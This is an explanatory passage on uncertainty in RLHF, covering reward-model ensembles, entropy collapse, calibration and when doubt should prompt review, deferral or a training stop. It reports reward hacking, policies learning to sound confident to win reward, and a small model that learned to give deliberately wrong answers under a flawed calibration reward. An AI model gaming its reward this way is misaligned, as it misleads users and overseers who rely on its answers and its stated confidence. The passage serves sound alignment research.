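# When the reward model is unsure and the policy is confident, or the reverse: which uncertainty should trigger deferral, review or a training stop

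## What does it mean for a reward model or a policy to be unsure?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error, scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely. A game has an obvious score, but nobody has managed to write a formula for how good a chatbot's answer is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains one model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains another to write answers that the first scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of post-training, the process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

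The policy is the model that writes answers, and the reward model scores them. One is often sure when the other is not. For example, a policy may write the same answer every time while the reward model's score for that answer is little better than a guess. Developers can measure both kinds of uncertainty, at least roughly. They need to know what those measurements mean before deciding whether to lower the score, get a second opinion, hand the decision to a person or stop training.

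### From preferences to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for modern RLHF. OpenAI started with a language model that had learned to answer questions by imitating answers people wrote. About 40 contractors then judged its output. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, each made up of the prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one (nine responses give 36 pairs).

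Next comes the reward model. This is a language model whose last layer now produces a single number, the score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. Because only the gaps between scores matter, adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself.

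In the last step the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is still the standard example. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL divergence D_KL measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy: it is zero when the two give every response the same probability. The number β sets the price of drifting. There is a good reason to charge one. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved responses from models that had not yet gone through this step, so the further the policy moves, the less the reward model has seen of what it now has to score.

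PPO also uses a critic, or value function, which is easily confused with the reward model. Lambert explains that a reward model estimates how good a whole answer is, while a critic estimates how much reward remains from a given point. The critic takes a partial response and predicts the score the current policy will end up with. Training compares the actual score with that prediction and reinforces choices that turned out better than expected. Because the prediction depends on the current policy, the critic has to keep learning as the policy changes, while the reward model normally stays fixed during this step. InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) follows the same practice, so a critic can inherit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer algorithms have no critic and instead compare several responses to the same prompt.

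### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates what people want, so when a policy is optimized hard enough against it, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimization and links it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Detecting that regime requires some access to the true reward. Human labels are expensive, so experimenters often use a gold reward, a stronger reward model that substitutes for human judgment and that the policy never trains against. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model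 does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy really has become better at earning a score that doesn't match what people want. Exploiting the evaluator's errors in this way is usually called reward hacking. A familiar example is a policy that writes long, confident-sounding answers, which score well without being any more helpful.

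### Measuring a policy's doubt

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it spreads probability over its whole vocabulary. Entropy measures how wide that spread is. At step t, with a standing for each possible next token,

$$H_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, average this over the tokens of a response, and then over responses and prompts, to get the policy entropy:

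$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H_t\right]$$

When people call a policy "confident", they usually mean that the entropy of its next-token distribution is low. Measured with natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1, and zero when only one token is possible. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy whether or not the answers improve.

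Token entropy also measures uncertainty about wording, which is a weakness. A policy that splits its probability between "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" has some token entropy even though it isn't unsure of the answer. Semantic entropy, a variant, groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring the spread.

### Measuring a reward model's doubt

A standard reward model produces one number with no error bar. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about all scalar reward models fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula. A predicted probability near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is unsure, because the prediction may be well founded and the two answers equally good.

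The common remedy is to train several reward models and see how far they differ. They can start from different random seeds or learn from different samples of the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, takes the average of the K scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

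Suppose five reward models score a response 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The average is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Another response gets −0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 2.4 and 2.6. Its average is also 1.1, but the standard deviation is 1.37. Training on the average alone would treat the two responses as equally good. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) illustrates this kind of disagreement with a chart of the scores that ten reward models gave one response.

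Only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter, so two reward models could agree on every comparison and still differ by ten points on every response, which would look like enormous disagreement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Without a step like this, the standard deviation between reward models can be meaningless.

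The same method works on critics. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the standard deviation across several critics. However, critics that disagree are making different forecasts of future reward rather than disagreeing about whether a finished answer is good.

### Doubt that more data could remove

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something you could in principle find out, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that study can't remove. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains the difference with a die. How many sides the die has is an epistemic question, and the result of the next roll is an aleatoric one.

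Both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty occur in RLHF. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably carelessness, and some is taste, such as whether an answer should be three sentences or three paragraphs. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because even a reward model that had learned everything about these labelers would still have to predict a split. If a reward model was trained on thousands of comparisons of cooking advice and none of advice on tenancy law, its uncertainty about a legal answer is epistemic. It comes from missing data, and a few hundred comparisons by lawyers would reduce it a lot.

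The two can look identical from outside. Suppose two reward models each predict how likely people are to prefer answer A to answer B. In one case both predict 50%. In another, one predicts 95% and its twin predicts 5%. The average is 50% either way. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to pull them apart, where Y is the label (1 if A wins, 0 if B does), X is the comparison and θ is the reward model:

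$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X,\theta]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The total uncertainty is 0.25 both when the two models each predict 50% and when one predicts 95% and the other 5%. In the first case, all of it is aleatoric, and another judge would only add one more vote to a tie. In the second, about 0.20 is epistemic and 0.05 aleatoric, and a better judge could settle the matter.

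"Uncertain rewards" can refer to epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, depending on the paper. *RewardUQ* treats only the label as random, so any uncertainty about the score itself is epistemic. Other designs have the reward model predict a distribution of rewards for each response. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes the variance of that distribution as a measure of ambiguity in the human data, which makes it aleatoric. Policy entropy doesn't separate the two. It can be high because a question has many good answers, such as what to name a grey cat, or because the policy hasn't learned the answer, such as when a treaty was signed.

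### Four combinations

Each signal runs along a scale, but splitting each into "sure" and "unsure" gives four cases. The replies below are invented.

| Case | A chatbot's reply | What the signals look like |
|---|---|---|
| Both sure | Asked for the capital of France: "Paris." | Nearly every sample is the same. All the reward models give it a similar high score. |
| Policy sure, reward model unsure | Asked whether a landlord can charge for repainting: "No. Repainting is always the landlord's cost." | Nearly every sample is the same. Scores run from −0.6 to 2.6: some reward models favour the direct answer, others penalise the word "always". |
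| Policy unsure, reward model sure | Asked how many days lie between 3 March and 19 May: "77 days." | Samples split between 76, 77 and 78. All the reward models score 77 well above the others. |
| Both unsure | Asked to explain an eighteenth-century mining lease: "The tenant owes a fifteenth of the ore, or possibly of its sale price." | Samples differ in substance. The reward models scatter on all of them. |

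A response can be poor even when the reward model and the policy are both confident. Eisenstein and colleagues reproduce a real reply that was long-winded and never answered the user, yet every reward model in their ensemble gave it a positive score. It takes experiments to find out how often agreement hides a shared mistake.

The two signals also have no common unit. Entropy depends on token probabilities, and disagreement is measured in points on a scale that the reward model's training happened to produce. Subtracting one from the other or comparing their sizes is meaningless without some calibration against actual errors. Even then, entropy measures how settled the policy's choice is, while disagreement estimates how far to trust the reward model's score.

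They are not independent witnesses either. Hahami and colleagues start from a well-known result about the training goal above, namely that the policy which maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model writes two answers equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points higher, the ideal policy will strongly favour that answer. With β at 0.05, the usual setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1, so the policy picks the higher-scoring answer 98% of the time when choosing between the two. It would be just as confident if the 0.2 difference were pure noise. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the policy in the same direction, so the policy's confidence is not independent evidence that the reward model's score is right.

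The overlap is only partial, because the formula also includes π_ref, which reflects what the model learned before any reward model scored it. The policy's uncertainty can also affect the reward model's score. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* describes a method called UALIGN, which gives the reward model the policy's semantic entropy as an input.

### Review, deferral and stopping

The mildest response to a doubtful score is pessimism, which means lowering the reward and continuing without gathering new information. The more demanding responses either gather new information or stop the process, and they apply at very different scales.

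In a review, a person or a stronger model rescores one response, or one comparison between two responses, and the new score replaces or corrects the old one. This usually happens during training. Review makes most sense when the uncertainty is epistemic, because the second judge needs information that the reward model lacks.

Deferral means that a person or a stronger model makes an agent's next decision in its place. An agent here is a policy that carries out tasks, such as editing files or booking travel. Deferral typically happens after training, while someone is waiting for the work. The reward model's uncertainty is available at that point only if the developer pays to keep the model running.

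In a training stop, developers halt the whole run or return to an earlier saved version of the policy (a checkpoint), and lose the computing time used since then. The evidence for a stop has to be a trend across many responses, not one strange reply. For example, reward models that agreed at the start of the run may drift further apart with every thousand steps.

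## Is a confident policy more likely to be right?

A confident policy is often more likely to be right, but reinforcement learning would make a policy confident even if the reward model's scores were little better than guesses. A trained policy's confidence reflects both what the model had learned about a question and how hard training pushed it towards one answer.

### From a score gap to near-certainty

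*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of which policy best meets the training goal in the previous section. Take one prompt, differentiate the goal with respect to the probability of each response y, and require the probabilities to sum to one. At the optimum,

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + c$$

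where c is the same for every response. Exponentiating both sides gives the formula from the previous section: the starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled. The result is older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory in 2007 and notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. In that comparison β is the temperature, and a low temperature freezes the policy into its highest-scoring state.

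Suppose the starting model writes answers A and B equally often and nothing else. The reward model scores A one point higher, and β is 0.1. Then

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{1/0.1} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}026, \qquad \pi^*(A) \approx 0.99995$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead for A means that people would choose A about 73% of the time. With β at 1, the policy would also write A 73% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power, so the policy writes A with probability 0.99995. This isn't irrational, since always writing A pleases the most people if 73% prefer it. But 0.99995 shouldn't be read as the probability that A is the better answer.

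The calculation does not include the reward model's uncertainty about the gap. If the plausible values of the true gap follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability that A is better is only 69%. The optimal policy still writes A 99.995% of the time, because only the average score enters the formula (unless the developer first subtracts a penalty for uncertainty). Even if the starting model had written B a hundred times as often as A, the trained policy would still favour A by about 220 to 1.

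Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO solves this formula for the reward, r, so the policy's probabilities, relative to the starting model's, take the place of the reward. A developer who uses DPO therefore has no separate score to check the policy's confidence against.

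*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a policy to concentrate its probability on a few responses, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that without the penalty, a policy can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Any mixture of correct responses would do equally well, so the objective permits collapse but doesn't require it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that training drifts towards collapse in practice because a model that writes token by token can memorise one valid answer much more easily than it can learn to spread its probability correctly over all of them.

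### How entropy collapses

Real training approaches the optimum in thousands of small steps. Researchers have studied those steps most closely in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the final answer to a problem, such as a maths question, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The checker is usually right, so a bad reward model can't explain how entropy changes there.

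In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families without a KL penalty and found that policy entropy fell steeply in run after run. By step 200, about a twelfth of the way through, the policies had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain. The paper fits the relationship with R = −a·e^H + b, where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The fitted score reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy reaches zero.

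Their explanation uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better it scored than the policy's average. In a simplified form of training, the change in entropy over one step is roughly

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta \,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage. The covariance is positive when the actions the policy already favours also score better than average.

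For example, suppose a policy gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. If the likelier token gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The covariance is +0.22, so entropy falls. If the unlikely token gets the reward of 1 instead, the covariance is −0.22 and entropy rises until the two tokens are equally likely. After that, the rewarded token is the likelier one, so the covariance turns positive and entropy falls towards zero. Any evaluator that consistently scores one token higher will eventually drive entropy towards zero, even if that token is wrong, because the advantages are calculated from the evaluator's scores.

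Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* that entropy tends to fall when training rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and to rise when training rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one. Entropy falls overall because a policy mostly samples its likely tokens, and on problems it can already solve those tokens are mostly right. Xu and colleagues likewise found that entropy-lowering updates consistently outweighed the others until entropy levelled off.

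Rewarding success narrows the policy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by leaving out part of the training signal. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter maths model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of responses without using a critic. Ordinary training ended with an entropy of 0.018. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantage ended at 0.015, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantage ended at 0.88.

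The covariance formula is a good explanation of why entropy tends to fall, but I wouldn't use it to predict how far. Cui and colleagues reported that it matched the observed changes exactly, but later work didn't confirm this. Hao and colleagues compared it with measured changes at individual tokens in three models and found rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.08. Their own approximation, which also accounts for how uncertain the policy is at each token, reached 0.61 to 0.72. Jin and colleagues also found weak correlations. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers normally train language models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

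It is also doubtful that a policy has to lose entropy to perform better. Jin and colleagues ran a version of GRPO that added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level of 0.37. That run ended with entropy at 0.31 and averaged 45.4% on five maths benchmarks, while the ordinary run ended at 0.018 and averaged 45.0%. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the resulting models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test, at three and seven billion parameters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites researchers who improved performance by deliberately minimising entropy. The level of entropy is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy is good, which makes it hard to use as a signal to stop training.

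### Calibration after training

A policy's confidence can be useful in two ways. It can be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure, sorts answers into confidence bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. Confidence can also discriminate, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A policy that gave every right answer 99% confidence and every wrong answer 98% would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

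Jin and colleagues measured the accuracy and confidence of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after GRPO training on about 17,000 maths problems. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 20% to 44%, but the model's confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Confidence here is the average log-probability per token in a response. Before training, it was generally higher for right responses than for wrong ones. After training, it was higher for both, and the gap between them was smaller.

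Jin and colleagues then varied the entropy. Adding a term that lowered entropy made the overconfidence worse, and adding terms that raised entropy made it milder. The runs ranked the same way on overconfidence as on entropy collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, showed a similar narrowing after GRPO, though right responses still had the higher average log-probability. Jin and colleagues call the link between collapse and miscalibration a potential correlation, which seems about right. They compared distributions of log-probabilities, which also depend on wording, and did not report ECE, so their evidence is mainly about discrimination.

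The choice of training algorithm can strongly affect calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model wrote a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result. Such a reward is highest on average for an honest forecast. Yet GRPO produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29, while PPO and two other methods stayed at 0.04 or below. All four methods had an accuracy of 67% or 68%.

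The cause was one step in GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the policy's forecasts for an experiment range from 60% to 95%. If the effect occurs, the log rewards range from −0.51 to −0.05. If it doesn't, they range from −0.92 to −3.0, more than four times as wide, because the 95% forecast is penalised heavily when it is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks that penalty far more than the reward for being right. The policy therefore moves towards higher forecasts, which makes the spreads more unequal and increases the distortion. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, GRPO's ECE fell to 0.036.

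In that experiment, the policy wrote down its confidence as a number, and the reward depended on that number. A policy can be nearly certain to write "60%" and still be well calibrated, if about 60% of the answers it marks that way are correct. Most training rewards only the answer, so it gives the policy no such incentive to state its confidence accurately.

### Stated confidence

Chatbot users usually see a response's wording rather than its token probabilities. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found one reason that wording became too confident under RLHF. They added a random confidence score to each response from a standard test of reward models. Even when two responses were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently preferred the one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 over the one with a score of 0 to 3, whether the responses were good or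 bad.

A policy trained against such a reward model can get higher reward by sounding sure. After PPO, the models' accuracy tended to improve, but their stated confidence was generally less calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered a Llama model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points on a set of school maths problems.

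More recent models have a subtler problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models a question and then how confident they were. Kumaran later showed each model its own answer again and had it either commit to that answer or reply "I don't know". If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict the model's choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer was right.

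Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across four models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the AUROC for commitment was typically 0.13 higher than for correctness when models rated their confidence in words, and 0.20 higher when they gave a number. For token probabilities, the difference was typically 0.02. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted commitment but was close to useless for predicting correctness. This gap also appeared in four reasoning models on harder questions.

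A model's stated confidence of 90% may mostly indicate that it will stick to its answer. That is useful to know about an agent, but it doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

### Training calibration directly

If rewarding answers alone makes policies overconfident, an obvious remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show how easily this can go wrong. Their models gave an answer along with a confidence c between 0 and 1. One of the reward schemes that worked pays

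$$1-(1-c)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad -c^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

If an answer has probability p of being right, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence c equal to p, which gives an expected reward of p². For example, a policy with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.09 on average if it states 30%, but −0.27 if it states 90%. Because p² rises with p, the policy can also increase its expected reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

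Doubling the calibration penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. If p is the policy's chance of being right, the best expected reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. For a question the policy has a 30% chance of getting right, that expected reward is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0.

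Qwen 2.5 3B learned to do this. Tan and colleagues tested it on question answering with some of the source material removed. When they rewarded only correctness, its accuracy was 21% on hard questions and 63% on easy ones. With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell to 10% on hard questions and 53% on easy ones. On one maths dataset it fell to nearly zero, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the working version of the reward, accuracy on the question-answering test was 20% on hard questions and 63% on easy ones.

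Rewarding only correctness generally produced the most overconfidence, and the better-designed schemes brought confidence much closer to accuracy. The models were small, with at most about four billion parameters, and every question had a clearly right or wrong answer. The method needs a reliable way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If an unreliable reward model were used for this, the policy would learn to predict the reward model's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

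### How much information survives

Confidence usually retains some information about correctness even after post-training. In Kumaran's four post-trained models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, while stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. The models were also more likely to abstain after a wrong answer than after a right one in every combination of model and question set, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

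The models appear to use this information, too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took the difference between a model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the activity on new questions. Raising this confidence signal made Gemma 3 27B abstain less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect. An agent's reluctance to answer is therefore connected to an internal confidence signal, even if its stated confidence reflects that signal poorly.

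How well a policy's confidence still predicts correctness after training depends on what training did to the ranking of answers. In the gene experiment, GRPO badly damaged calibration but lowered AUROC only from 0.72 to 0.69. The forecasts became far too extreme, but their order stayed mostly intact. This kind of damage is often easy to repair. Kumaran and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw token scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. This can correct inflated confidence without changing the ranking of the options. It can't restore a difference between right and wrong answers that training has erased, and Jin and colleagues observed that difference narrowing.

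The strongest results for token probabilities also come from multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token and its probability doesn't depend on phrasing. Recalibration requires questions with known answers. Maths and trivia have plenty of these, but for advice on a tenancy dispute, the only affordable grader may be the reward model that made the policy confident.

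## Does a reward model's uncertainty show where it is wrong?

A reward model's uncertainty partly shows where it is wrong. If two reward models make sharply different predictions about the same pair of answers, at least one is badly wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because reward models trained on the same comparisons and built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes.

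### Scores and gaps

The standard deviation of reward models' scores can show disagreement where there is none. Suppose one reward model scores answers A and B at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and 0. Both put A one point ahead, so under the Bradley–Terry formula both predict that 73% of people would choose A. Although the models agree completely on this prediction, the standard deviation of their scores is 2.8 points for each answer. The standard deviation of the gap between A and B is zero, which correctly reflects their agreement.

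The error gets worse if a developer uses the score intervals to bound the probability that one answer is preferred. *RewardUQ* does this by comparing the top of one answer's interval with the bottom of the other's. With intervals one standard deviation either side of the average, these two reward models would produce a range from 1% to 99.9%, even though both predict the same probability.

Real reward models can score the same answer differently even when they are trained under identical conditions. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten such models tested on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The median variance of the better answer's score ranged from 3.81 on chat questions to 5.14 on safety questions, a standard deviation of roughly two points. Part of that variance could come from models that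 score every answer higher or lower than the others do, so the paper also reports the variance of the gap between the two answers' scores. The models still disagreed about some preferences, though much less on reasoning questions.

One solution is the centring penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use, which would turn both (5, 4) and (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model that reads both answers and outputs only the gap. A reward model trained on ratings of single answers, such as marks out of five, doesn't have the problem because the ratings fix the scale, but good ratings are scarcer than comparisons.

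### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

Training ten complete reward models takes about ten times as much compute as training one, so many researchers let the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. *RewardUQ* covers three such designs. The first puts 20 small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model. The second trains eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust every layer of a shared model. The third runs a DPO-trained model 20 times, switching off different random parts of its last internal layer each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. All three designs measure uncertainty by the spread of the scores.

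An ensemble measures how much a score depends on chance in training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* gives two reasons why this dependence can be large: reward models typically learn from only hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and their training is brief and randomized, so each one ends up with different parameters. An ensemble can't detect an error that comes from something its members share. If a frozen language model represents a safe dose and a dangerous one almost identically, all 20 scoring networks on top of it will give the two doses almost the same score.

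A Bayesian last layer replaces the copies with a calculation. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers z, its features, and the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Many sets of weights fit the comparisons reasonably well. The Laplace approximation describes them with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting set. In the simplified version that *RewardUQ* uses, the evidence from the comparisons accumulates in a matrix H, and the uncertainty of the gap between two responses follows from it:

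$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^{+}-z^{-})(z^{+}-z^{-})^{\top}, \qquad u(y_1,y_2) = \sqrt{(z_1-z_2)^{\top} H^{-1} (z_1-z_2)}$$

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior toward small weights. A comparison provides evidence only about the features on which its two responses differ.

Suppose one feature tracks politeness and another tracks legal accuracy. The data contain 400 comparisons of answers that differ by one unit in politeness, and four of answers that differ by one unit in legal accuracy. With λ at 1, the diagonal entries of H are 401 and 5. The uncertainty about a one-unit gap is then 1/√401, or 0.05, for politeness, and 1/√5, or 0.45, for legal accuracy, which is higher because the data contain fewer comparisons for it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies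 the same calculation to the advantage, replacing z₁ − z₂ with the difference between a response's features and the average for its group.

This kind of uncertainty can be used to test whether the reward gap between two answers differs from zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for a linear last layer and uses them for this test, accounting for differences in labelers' reliability. In the example above, a 0.6-point lead on legal accuracy alone has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.5, so it could easily be noise. The same lead on politeness has an interval from 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes zero.

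These intervals assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the features leave out something people care about, more comparisons will narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

### Distance from the training data

A third approach measures how far a response lies from the reward model's training data. The best-known method is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones in the model's internal representation. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples.

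In Xu, Lu and colleagues' version, the model takes a pair of answers and divides its raw estimate of the gap between them by an uncertainty u, which is close to 1 near the training data and larger elsewhere. If the raw gap is 2 and u is 1, the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer the first answer. If u is 4, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the prediction falls to 62%. On two benchmarks, the model was wrong more often on pairs with higher uncertainty.

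*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, rates SNGP as one of the strongest methods that need only a single model. SNGP matches full ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while using close to the computation of a single run of one model. Unlike separately trained models, however, it can't represent the possibility that quite different weights would have fitted the data equally well.

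Placing a Gaussian process on top of a neural network doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty estimates will track error well. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates with a known standard for the error they should reflect. Estimates from a variant of SNGP had a correlation of 0.65 with that standard, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also uses a Gaussian process on learned features. The benchmark was general, so these figures may not apply to reward models.

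Measuring an answer's distance from the training data doesn't reveal errors that the reward model learned from misleading data. If labelers consistently preferred confident-sounding wrong answers to hesitant right ones, another confident-sounding wrong answer would be close to the training data and so get a low uncertainty.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a reward model's new scores, based on its past errors on responses with trusted ratings. Suppose a developer sets aside 99 rated responses and records how far the reward model's score was from each rating. For a 90% interval, the developer takes the 90th smallest of these errors. If that error is 0.8, a new response that scores 3.0 gets an interval from 2.2 to 3.8. When the new response's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of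 being among the 90 smallest, which would put the response's trusted rating inside the interval.

The argument works for any reward model, though a bad one will get wide intervals. It requires exchangeability, which means the new response has to be like another random draw from the pool that supplied the 99.

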